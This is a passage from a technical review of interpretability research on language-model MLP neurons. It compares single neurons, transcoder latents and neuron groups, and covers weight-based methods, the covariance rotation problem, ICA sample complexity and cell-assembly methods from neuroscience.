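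They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both align with the same neuron. They measure alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and use a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster, which the cutoff separates from the other latents.

The table gives their results for 13 public transcoders, with a cutoff of 0.7. "Early" means the first half of the model's layers and "late" the second half. Some Gemma models have two transcoders, one of which allows more latents to be active per token.

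| Transcoder | Dictionary, early | Dictionary, late | Activations, early | Activations, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, fewer active | 2.1% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, more active | 4.9% | 6.7% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fewer active | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, more active | 6.7% | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
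| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.5% | 7.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary but a large part of the activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. They account for more than half of activations in the late layers of seven of the 13 transcoders, but not in the early layers of any.

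Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting points, then counted the latents in one that closely matched a latent in the other. With 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, which is close to the 20,480 units you get by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. The other latents often stayed close to their random starting directions, while neuron features moved far from theirs.

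These transcoders used the TopK method, but the results differed for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent has its own learned activation cutoff. Of 262,000 latents, 67,000 had a match in the second run, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 reproducible latents did not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents, which seriously challenge the idea that transcoders learn nothing stable except copies of neurons. Some may correspond to neuron groups.

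Another test compared the transcoder's *Jacobian* with the real layer's. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. The two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached about 0.05.

However, this test favours single neurons over groups. The layer's Jacobian is a sum of terms, one per neuron, and each term pairs a neuron's input direction with its output direction. A latent for a group must combine the input directions into one vector and the output directions into another, so it also pairs each neuron's input with the other neurons' outputs. If the group's m neurons have equal weight and their directions are all at right angles, even a perfect latent for the group has a similarity of only 1/√m with the neurons' own Jacobian, which is 0.5 for four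 neurons and 0.32 for ten. Low scores are therefore weak evidence against groups, especially large ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers and added a trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layers with transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layers' output vectors more accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for predictions.

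### Looking for small groups among the other latents

In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski ask whether the remaining latents are combinations of a few neurons. Their main example is a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 respond. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". None of them represents "red" specifically, but two transcoder latents do. The decoder of one is approximately

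0.68·N5039 + 0.38·N7405 + 0.15·N10100 + 0.09·N4137,

where each N stands for the output direction of the neuron with that number. This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. In effect, the latent uses the general colour neuron to select the "red" cases from the mixed activations of neuron 5039.

To look for this structure more widely, they proposed two ways of training transcoders. A *Neuron Feature Transcoder* gives each neuron 16 latents, which can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest in the layer. It keeps the four most active latents for each neuron, then applies the usual limit on the total number. A polysemantic neuron's latents can then divide its activations into clusters with clearer meanings.

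The other procedure adds a *Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss* to training. The latents start out pointing in neuron directions. At each training step, the procedure finds the four neurons whose input and output directions best match each latent's encoder and decoder. It adds up the four input directions, weighted by their similarity to the encoder, and does the same with the output directions for the decoder. If cⱼᵉⁿᶜ and cⱼᵈᵉᶜ are the cosine similarities between latent j's two vectors and these sums, the extra loss is

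−λ·Σⱼ (cⱼᵉⁿᶜ + cⱼᵈᵉᶜ),

with λ = 0.05. The loss is lower when both vectors are close to combinations of the same four neurons. But a latent that matches a single neuron can also get a near-perfect score, so the procedure does not require a group.

Both procedures reproduced the layer about as well as ordinary training. With 32 latents active per token, an ordinary transcoder left 19.5 percent of the output variance unexplained, compared with 22.1 percent for the Neuron Feature Transcoder and 21.3 percent with the extra loss. With both procedures, neuron features accounted for more than 60 percent of activations. The extra loss seems to have drawn latents towards single neurons. When an ordinary latent was active, at least one of its second- to fourth-closest neurons was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 77 percent of the time. With the extra loss, this fell to 57 percent.

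They then tested whether a few other neurons could identify the clusters within a neuron's activations. For each of 50 random neurons, they formed clusters with each type of transcoder and, as a baseline, with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm that grouped tokens by the activations of all the other neurons. They gave a language model text that strongly activated the four neurons closest to each of two clusters, and asked it which cluster a new passage came from. Its accuracy was 76 percent with k-means, 73 percent with the ordinary transcoder, 66 percent with the extra loss and 60 percent with the Neuron Feature Transcoder, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

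So neither new procedure identified small groups better than ordinary methods did. The success of k-means is more encouraging for using activation statistics, because it relied only on which neurons were active on each token and needed no dictionary. But it started from a known neuron and the tokens that strongly activated it, which is easier than searching the whole layer for unknown groups.

### Weak activations and larger models

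Most of the evidence for single neurons concerns strong activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model only the strongest examples, it could tell two neurons apart about as well as two transcoder latents. With examples from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse on neurons. A feature that shifts ten neurons by only one standard deviation each would rarely put any of their activations among the layer's strongest, so methods that rely on strong activations would usually miss its group.

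Removing weak activations has little effect on average loss, which is some evidence that such groups matter little. But an average can hide large effects on a few tokens. If removing a group doubled the loss on one token in a thousand, the average loss would rise by only about 0.1 percent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, which ordinary text may not include.

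A single model is also a narrow basis for a general claim about sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, therefore measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use the whole MLP layer on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

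| Model family | Sizes | Neurons per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent in the largest model. That is still about 4,600 of the 21,504 neurons in an average layer, far more than the few dozen that researchers typically keep when they compare neurons with transcoders.

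The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert. Their method keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and all of those in the shared expert, which inneratom-ai calculates is about 18 percent of all active neurons. Ranking neurons from the selected and shared experts together reduces the share that must be kept to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

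These counts are evidence against the claim that models use only a few neurons at a time, but they are not direct evidence for groups. A larger model could need more neurons because it represents more features on each token, each with its own neuron, or because more neurons share each feature.

### Where groups are still needed

Single neurons detect many common properties of text well. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the best single neuron with the best transcoder latent on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming languages and factual recall. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron did better on 70 tasks, the latent did better on 18, and they tied on 25.

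Single neurons do worse than latents at detecting specific phrases in the early layers, however. For 1,500 two-word phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the latent that best detected each phrase in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated them contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the latents but for none of the neurons. Even a good dictionary may miss these phrases, though. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure for latents was 21.7 percent with one type of transcoder and 2.6 percent with another.

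Combining neurons improved detection considerably. AUC, the usual score for this task, is the probability that a random example with the phrase ranks above a random one without it. Across the six layers of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron scored 0.85 to 0.89, eight neurons scored 0.98 to 0.99, and one latent scored 0.96 to 0.99. A group of eight neurons therefore contains about as much information about a phrase as a dedicated latent, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in smaller models.

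Even for phrases, larger models may need fewer groups, apparently because more neurons allow more phrases to have their own neuron. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 neurons in the routed experts of each layer, the best single neuron's top example contained the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases.

In later layers, the best candidates for groups are the reproducible JumpReLU latents that match no single neuron, and concepts such as "red", which a few neurons together can distinguish from each neuron's other meanings. Nobody has established how many of these candidates correspond to small groups.

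If phrases are the main use for groups, the groups will be hard to detect from covariances, because rare features need the most text. The rarest of the 1,500 phrases occur about three times per million tokens, so a pairwise test would need about 6.6 billion tokens even for shifts of five standard deviations. Such a search would take a lot of compute, but it is possible because the researcher would only have to run the first six of the model's 34 layers.

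## The case for reading groups from the weights

The main argument for looking for neuron groups in the weights is that the weights that respond to a rare phrase are always in the model, while the covariance it produces may be detectable only after billions of tokens. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about ten times in a sample of ten million, but a model trained on a trillion tokens has had about a million chances to adjust its weights to it.

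### Groups as codes

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, build this view into a theory they call *feature channel coding*. Each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons, and the weights send all of the feature's inputs to every neuron in the set. Their first example is a layer that detects when two yes-or-no inputs, x₃ and x₆, are both 1. The weight matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Columns 3 and 6 are identical, with a 1 for neurons 4 and 10 and a 0 for all the others. With a bias of −1, both neurons compute

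ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Neurons 4 and 10 are therefore a neuron group in which each member computes the whole feature. The repetition is useful when a layer has many features and their codes overlap. A wrong combination of inputs may activate one neuron of a code, but it will rarely activate most of them.

Adler and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such codes by training a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The network had to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns for each pair were nearly identical. For instance, the pair x₃ and x₁₁ had the code {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, and neuron 4 belonged to four codes. The code for x₄, which belongs to another pair, shares only neurons 0 and 4 with the code for x₃. When x₃ and x₄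 are both on, a neuron with a negative output weight offsets the signal from those two neurons.

This small network had twice as many neurons as pairs, yet training produced overlapping groups, so features do not always get their own neurons when there is room. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that there are many more solutions with overlapping codes than with one neuron per feature, which would make gradient descent more likely to find an overlapping one.

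They also recovered the pairs from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the input whose weight column correlated most strongly with its own. They tested ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. The matches were almost always right once the network made few errors on new inputs. The method relies on each input belonging to exactly one pair, which would not be true of features in a language model.

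For a harder task, the researchers used 32 inputs and random sets of four. For each set, they counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights from all four inputs. With four sets and 64 hidden neurons, the average was 14 neurons per set. Random input-weight signs would give about 2, since about half of the neurons had positive output weights. The difference was smaller in more crowded networks. With 64 sets, these patterns were about twice as common as in random matrices when the hidden layer was small, and almost 1.7 times as common when it had 128 neurons. The researchers were confirming codes for features they already knew, which is easier than discovering unknown ones.

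The weight matrix has limited room for codes. In a layer of j neurons and ℓ inputs, about half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which leaves jℓ/4 positive entries. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so k sets can have about jℓ/(16k) neurons each. When j, ℓ and k are all 32, the limit is about 2 neurons per set, and the trained networks came very close to it. Errors began to accumulate once the average fell below 1.5 to 2 neurons, at roughly one feature per neuron, so these networks failed before they reached superposition. Groups in a full layer may therefore be very small, which favours a pairwise search over PCA.

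### The covariance that a code produces

Suppose x₃ and x₆ are independent and each is 1 on a fraction r of tokens, so both are 1 on a fraction q = r² of tokens. Neurons 4 and 10 have activation 1 on those tokens and 0 on the rest. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each neuron gives the one-feature model with a = 1 and m = 2.

For a layer with K features whose codes share no neurons, let C be the p by K matrix with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's code. Let F be the K by K covariance matrix of the features themselves. The covariance of the activations is

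Σ = C·F·Cᵀ + σ²·I.

The weights determine C, and the text determines F. If the text never contains a feature, the corresponding row and column of F are zero and its code disappears from Σ, although C is unchanged.

Rare inputs have almost the same effect. The table gives the number of tokens needed to detect a code of ten neurons in a layer of 10,000 when σ = 0.2, which means the feature shifts each member by 5σ.

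| Frequency of each input | Frequency of both together | Every pair | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.09% | 73,000 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 5.9 million | 16 million |
| 0.3% | 0.0009% | 730 million | 2 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 59 billion | 160 billion |

Making both inputs ten times rarer multiplies the required text by 10,000, but the weights are the same in every row of the table. Two columns of the weight matrix have entries for the same ten neurons. If codes were random sets of ten, two unrelated columns would share any neurons only about 1 percent of the time, so a match on all ten would be obvious.

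The independence assumption exaggerates the problem for phrases, since "social" and "security" occur together far more often than they would by chance. The contrast also assumes that the model has learned a clean code. The column-matching method failed on networks trained on too little data, and a language model has seen the fewest examples of the rarest features.

Overlapping codes weaken the covariance further, but the weight columns for x₂ and x₄ remain identical. In the introductory example, the code for x₂ and x₄ shares neuron 2 with the code for x₇ and x₉. Neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₂ + x₄ + x₇ + x₉ − 1), which is positive when any two of the four inputs are on. Only two of the six possible pairs are features. If the inputs are rare and independent, neuron 2 has a correlation of only about 1/√6, or 0.41, with a neuron in just one of the two codes, even without noise. Two neurons that are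 each in four codes and share one would have a correlation of about 1/28.

A covariance search could also miss neurons that help to compute the feature. In the network trained on pairs, neurons with negative output weights tended to have input weights of opposite sign for the two inputs of a pair. An idealised neuron of this kind computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁), which is positive when x₃ is on and x₁₁ is off, and counts as evidence against the feature. It is never active together with the code for the pair. With r = 0.01, its correlation with a neuron in that code is about −0.001, so it would look unrelated to the group, although its weights connect it to the same two inputs.

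### Comparing weights and covariances in language models

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for agreement between the two kinds of evidence in BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a *singular value decomposition* to split each weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches the input direction. The singular values of a random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so values outside its range are a sign of learning.

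They then computed the covariance of the activations that enter each matrix. For each input direction of the matrix, they measured overlap as the largest inner product with any eigenvector of that covariance. In BERT's tenth block, the matrix that leads into the MLP had singular values both above and below the Marchenko–Pastur range. The directions for these values had overlaps of more than 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space. Directions with singular values inside the range had considerably lower overlaps. The singular values of the attention layers' output matrices mostly fell within the range, and their directions showed little overlap.

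Most of these comparisons concern the residual stream. Only the down projection takes the neurons' activations as input, and its results were mixed. In block 10 of Pythia, the directions with the largest and smallest singular values both overlapped with covariance eigenvectors, but in block 15 the directions with the smallest values did not. In Llama, the directions with the smallest values overlapped in block 5 but hardly at all in block 10. Staats and colleagues suspect that Llama's gated design makes some of the down projection's weights redundant.

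They also followed Pythia through training. The singular directions did not overlap with the covariance at the start, but after 1,000 updates those with large singular values had begun to align with it in every type of matrix. Those with small singular values aligned later. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the MLP matrices damaged Pythia's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle of the range.

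Training therefore makes the weights and the activation covariance share some directions, but this is weak evidence about neuron groups. Singular vectors can mix overlapping groups as eigenvectors do, because they can have nonzero entries for every neuron and must be orthogonal to one another. The overlap measure also counts a match with any eigenvector, even one with very little variance, so a high score need not involve a spike.

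### Splitting neurons by the tokens they promote

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for reading weights in large models. It starts from the model's *unembedding matrix* U, which turns a residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by U shows which tokens w aligns with. If w represents one clear concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average.

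*Kurtosis* measures this. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with Gaussian scores, raising 50 scores by ten standard deviations increases the kurtosis to about 7.5. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B.

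ROTATE looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but stays close to w. It minimises

−λ·log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims and v is a reflection of w, so it keeps the same length. After finding one such vector, or *vocabulary channel*, the algorithm masks the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and starts again. Fifty rounds produce a set of channels that together reconstruct w with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

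The researchers tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as *faithful* if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. To test *completeness*, the researchers gave another language model a text that activated the neuron and asked it to pick the right channel description from five. The comparison method used the SAE latents most closely aligned with the neuron's weights.

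| Layer | Faithful, ROTATE | Faithful, best SAE | Complete, ROTATE | Complete, best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

Random channels scored 17 to 25 percent on faithfulness and 20 percent on completeness. Removing a channel from a neuron's output vector made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent in text decoded from the vector, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 percent more frequent. The search for channels uses no text, but the descriptions and tests used activations from 2 million tokens.

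ROTATE shows that weights alone can reveal interpretable structure in a full-sized model, but it splits individual neurons into channels and does not group neurons. Matching channels across neurons might produce groups, though Avrahamy and colleagues did not test this. The method also depends on concepts having recognisable tokens. Its advantage was greatest in the middle and late layers, whereas the best evidence for small groups comes from early layers.

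### Obstacles in full language models

Nobody has yet read feature channel codes from a full language model, and Avrahamy and colleagues still describe them as a finding about small networks. The main difficulty is that the inputs to a language model's MLP layer are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning, so no column of the weight matrix corresponds to a feature such as "social" or "security". If a researcher knew a feature's direction in the residual stream, multiplying the weight matrix by that direction would give the feature's column, with one entry per neuron.

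Adler and colleagues express this by writing a layer's weight matrix as a product C·D. The matrix D turns the previous layer's codes into one value per feature, and C sends each value to the neurons that use it. They argue that SAEs and transcoders work because they approximate D. But relying on an SAE would make the method depend on activations again, so they want to find D from the weights as well. They have begun to do this for networks with an embedding layer before the single hidden layer, but describe their results as limited.

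Another approach combines weights with data through the empirical neural tangent kernel, the measure of similarity between inputs that PIRAMID compared with PCA. For a model with output f and weights w₁, w₂, and so on, the kernel's entry for two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂wᵢ)·(∂f(x′)/∂wᵢ).

The post *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* starts from the conjecture that the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), computed at the end of training, can sometimes closely approximate the function a network has learned. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) found that the kernel's leading eigenvectors matched the known features of two toy models, one built to show superposition and one trained on modular addition. Computing the kernel layer by layer also helped show which layer held a feature, which is less specific than identifying a group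 of neurons.

In the modular addition model, the kernel's eigenvectors turned towards the features as the network learned them, and a gap opened in the kernel's spectrum afterwards. Lin set out to use mean field theory to test whether either pattern holds more generally. On 25 November 2026, in *Progress Report*, Lin announced that the programme was giving the kernel lower priority as a way to identify features. The kernel's closest matches with known features are in toy models.

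## Whether covariance alone can tell overlapping groups apart

The activation covariance adds up the effects of all the neuron groups in a layer. Different sets of groups can produce the same covariance, and no method that uses only the covariance can then tell them apart, even with unlimited text. This is the first question on which the five positions disagree. The problem affects methods that infer groups from eigenvalues or search the covariance for small sets of neurons. Sparse dictionaries use the activations on each token, which contain more information, and methods that use the weights don't need the covariance. How serious the problem is depends on how much the groups overlap and what else the researcher can assume about them.

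### The rotation problem

Let s be the list of K feature values on a token. Assume that the features are uncorrelated, and measure each one from its mean in units of its standard deviation, so that the covariance of s is the identity matrix. Let A be a p by K matrix whose columns give each feature's effect on every neuron. Then x = b + A·s + ε, and

Σ = A·Aᵀ + σ²·I.

Now take any K by K rotation matrix R, which satisfies R·Rᵀ = I, and replace A with A·R:

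(A·R)·(A·R)ᵀ = A·R·Rᵀ·Aᵀ = A·Aᵀ.

Replacing A with A·R leaves the covariance unchanged, even though each column of A·R can be a mixture of several columns of A. The feature values for the mixed columns, Rᵀ·s, are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and combining them with those columns gives the same activations on every token. The covariance therefore can't be used to distinguish the original features from the mixtures.

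The covariance leaves one angle undetermined when there are two features, and 4,950 angles when there are 100. The ambiguity is larger if the features may be correlated with one another, because R can then be any invertible matrix.

Of the possible descriptions, PCA picks the one whose columns are at right angles. Two features whose groups share neurons usually have directions that are not at right angles, so PCA usually cannot return them.

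### Two groups that share two neurons

Take six neurons with noise variance 1 and two uncorrelated features of equal strength θ. One shifts neurons 1 to 4 and the other shifts neurons 3 to 6. The covariance is

Σ = I + θ·(v₁·v₁ᵀ + v₂·v₂ᵀ),

with v₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and v₂ = ½(0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The inner product of v₁ and v₂ is ½. Multiplying the matrix in brackets by v₁ + v₂ therefore gives 1.5(v₁ + v₂), and multiplying it by v₁ − v₂ gives 0.5(v₁ − v₂). So the two leading eigenvectors are proportional to

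(1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1),

and they add 1.5θ and 0.5θ to the noise variance. As with the overlapping groups in the section on sparse dictionaries, neither eigenvector is a group. The second even looks like a feature that raises neurons 1 and 2 while lowering 5 and 6. More text only makes the sample eigenvectors converge to these two vectors more closely.

Unequal strengths help identify only the stronger group. If the first feature is four times as strong as the second, the leading eigenvector is about (1, 1, 1.15, 1.15, 0.15, 0.15), which is close to the first group. But the second eigenvector is about (−0.61, −0.61, 0.39, 0.39, 1, 1), which still has large entries for neurons 1 and 2, although they are not in the second group.

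Overlap also makes it harder to count the groups. One group by itself produces an isolated eigenvalue when θ exceeds √γ. In the equal-strength example, the second eigenvalue is isolated only if 0.5θ exceeds √γ, so showing that there are two groups takes four times as many tokens as detecting either one alone.

### Assumptions about membership

The researcher can sometimes choose the right rotation by assuming something about the groups. Each neuron can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the two features. Neurons 1 and 2 are at (1, 0), neurons 5 and 6 at (0, 1), and neurons 3 and 4 at (1, 1). A rotation turns all the points together around the origin. If features only raise activations, no coordinate can be negative. The lines from the origin to neurons 1 and 5 are at right angles, so these neurons must lie on the two axes, and only the original description is possible.

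As with non-negative PCA, this assumption about signs is doubtful for gated neurons. Sparsity is a weaker assumption that also works in the example. The true columns have eight nonzero entries in total, the eigenvectors have ten, and all other rotations give twelve.

Both assumptions are more reliable when each group has neurons that no other group uses, although such neurons are not always necessary. Without them, even small groups of rising neurons can be ambiguous. For example, suppose three neurons each have variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1. A single feature could shift all three, with noise of variance 1 in each neuron, or three independent features could each shift one pair, with no noise. Knowing the noise level would rule out one of these explanations, but in a real layer it is unknown and can differ between neurons.

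The activations themselves easily distinguish one feature shared by three neurons from three separate features, each shared by a different pair. A single feature makes all three neurons rise on the same tokens. If the features are separate, the one that raises the first two neurons doesn't make the third any more likely to rise. Covariance describes only pairs of neurons, so it cannot capture this difference.

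### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses the shape of the features' distributions to find the rotation. It first centres the data and *whitens* them, rescaling them so that the variance is 1 in every direction and all covariances are zero. If there is no noise, only a rotation is left to find. ICA then looks for directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

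This works because mixing independent variables makes them look more Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, the kurtosis minus its Gaussian value of 3, shows this exactly. If two independent features with variance 1 have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, a direction at angle φ to the first has excess kurtosis

κ₁·cos⁴φ + κ₂·sin⁴φ.

If both equal κ, this is largest when the direction matches one of the features and falls to κ/2 halfway between them.

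For a feature that is active on a fraction q of tokens, the excess kurtosis is

1/(q(1−q)) − 6,

which is close to 1/q when q is small. At q = 0.01 it is 95. In the two-group example, whitening turns the eigenvectors into the directions halfway between the features, where the excess kurtosis is only 47.5. Among 10,000 tokens, about 99 have only the first feature, 99 only the second, and one has both. After whitening, the tokens with a single feature therefore lie in two directions at right angles, and ICA only has to line up its axes with them.

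The same formula shows why at most one feature can be Gaussian. If both are, κ₁ and κ₂ are zero and every angle gives the same result. No other statistic can identify the right angle either, because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. If only one feature is Gaussian, ICA can find the other, and the Gaussian feature is the remaining direction.

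Rare features are very far from Gaussian, so they suit ICA well. More common features can cause problems. An on/off feature that is active with probability q ≈ 0.21 has zero excess kurtosis, even though it is not Gaussian. Its distribution is skewed, but the usual ICA measures don't account for skewness.

When the activations contain background noise, whitening with the total variance does not leave the directions of overlapping groups at right angles. In the two-group example with θ = 0.25, they end up about 65 degrees apart. Subtracting the noise variance before whitening corrects this, if the researcher can estimate that variance.

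### How many tokens ICA needs

Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, study a case where the covariance contains no information at all. In their *spiked cumulant model*, a data point with d dimensions is

x = S·(√β·g·v + z),

where z is Gaussian noise, v is the hidden direction, g is a non-Gaussian variable such as a random choice of +1 or −1, and β sets the strength. The matrix S divides the component along v by √(1+β), which makes the covariance exactly the identity. PCA therefore cannot tell these data from pure noise.

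With unlimited computation, v can be detected from a number of samples proportional to d. Székely and colleagues checked this in small dimensions by testing every candidate direction with entries of equal size, and the success rate rose steeply at about the predicted sample size. The low-degree method predicts that efficient algorithms need a number of samples that grows like d². Neural networks trained to distinguish the two kinds of data succeeded with around d² samples. With the same amount of data, *random features*, a method that keeps the first layer of a network fixed at random weights, did no better than guessing.

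Popular ICA algorithms need far more. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, analyse FastICA, the most widely used one. It starts from a random unit vector w and repeatedly replaces it with

E[x·G′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)]·w,

rescaled to length one, where E is the average over the data and G is a function that measures how non-Gaussian the projection w·x is. They prove that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find v in one step. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new sample per step, needs about d³.

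The search is slow to start because a random w has an overlap of only about 1/√d with v. In PCA, the objective grows with the square of the overlap, but whitening removes that term and leaves the fourth power. In 10,000 dimensions, the initial overlap is about 0.01 and its fourth power is 10⁻⁸, so the objective is almost flat at first. Ricci and colleagues show that averaging the objective over directions far from w reduces the number of samples gradient descent needs to about d², but only if G suits the data. Kurtosis suits the data in their model, whereas the standard choices of G leave the number at d³.

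The table applies these growth rates to a whole layer of 10,000 neurons and to a smaller space of 100 dimensions, ignoring constants.

| Method | Growth rate | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | d | 100 | 10,000 |
| Best efficient methods | d² | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 100 million | 10 quadrillion |

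The constants could differ a lot for language models. A random choice of +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, while a feature active on one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of 995. But the text also has to contain enough examples of the feature. Real data can be easier than the theory suggests. On small patches of photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer than d⁴. They think the strongly non-Gaussian structure of images compensates for the algorithm's poor scaling.

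Running PCA first makes ICA much less demanding. If 100 eigenvalues stand above the bulk, ICA only needs to find a rotation within the 100-dimensional space spanned by their eigenvectors, and even the requirement for FastICA becomes practical. But PCA discards any group too weak to produce an eigenvalue above the bulk, so ICA can't find it.

For rare features, this can discard good evidence. In the weak group from earlier sections, a feature shifts ten neurons by σ on one token in a thousand. Along its true direction, the feature raises the variance by 1 percent, which is about 7 standard errors with a million tokens. It also produces an excess kurtosis of about 0.1, which is about 20 standard errors if the noise is Gaussian. The kurtosis is therefore stronger evidence than the variance, but using it requires finding the direction in a 10,000-dimensional space. Heavy-tailed noise would weaken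 this advantage because it has excess kurtosis of its own.

### Cell assemblies in the brain

Neuroscientists have used this combination of PCA and ICA for years to find *cell assemblies*, groups of brain cells that tend to fire together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that these groups are the basic units of information processing in the brain. Finding them is very similar to finding neuron groups in a language model, with short time intervals in place of tokens and counts of electrical spikes in place of activations.

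In *Principal component analysis of ensemble recordings reveals cell assemblies*, Peyrache, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned rules in a maze and while they slept before and after. They counted each cell's spikes in 100-millisecond intervals, scaled the counts to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the correlation matrix. They kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. With about 30 cells per recording, the largest noise eigenvalue should vary by only about 0.1, and the leading eigenvalues in their three example sessions exceeded the edge by at least four or five times that amount.

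They then measured how strongly each pattern reappeared during sleep. Patterns that existed before the task could also reappear, so they compared sleep after the task with sleep before it. Checking a pattern on separate data guards against chance correlations, but it cannot distinguish a single assembly from a mixture, since a mixture of two real assemblies would also reappear.

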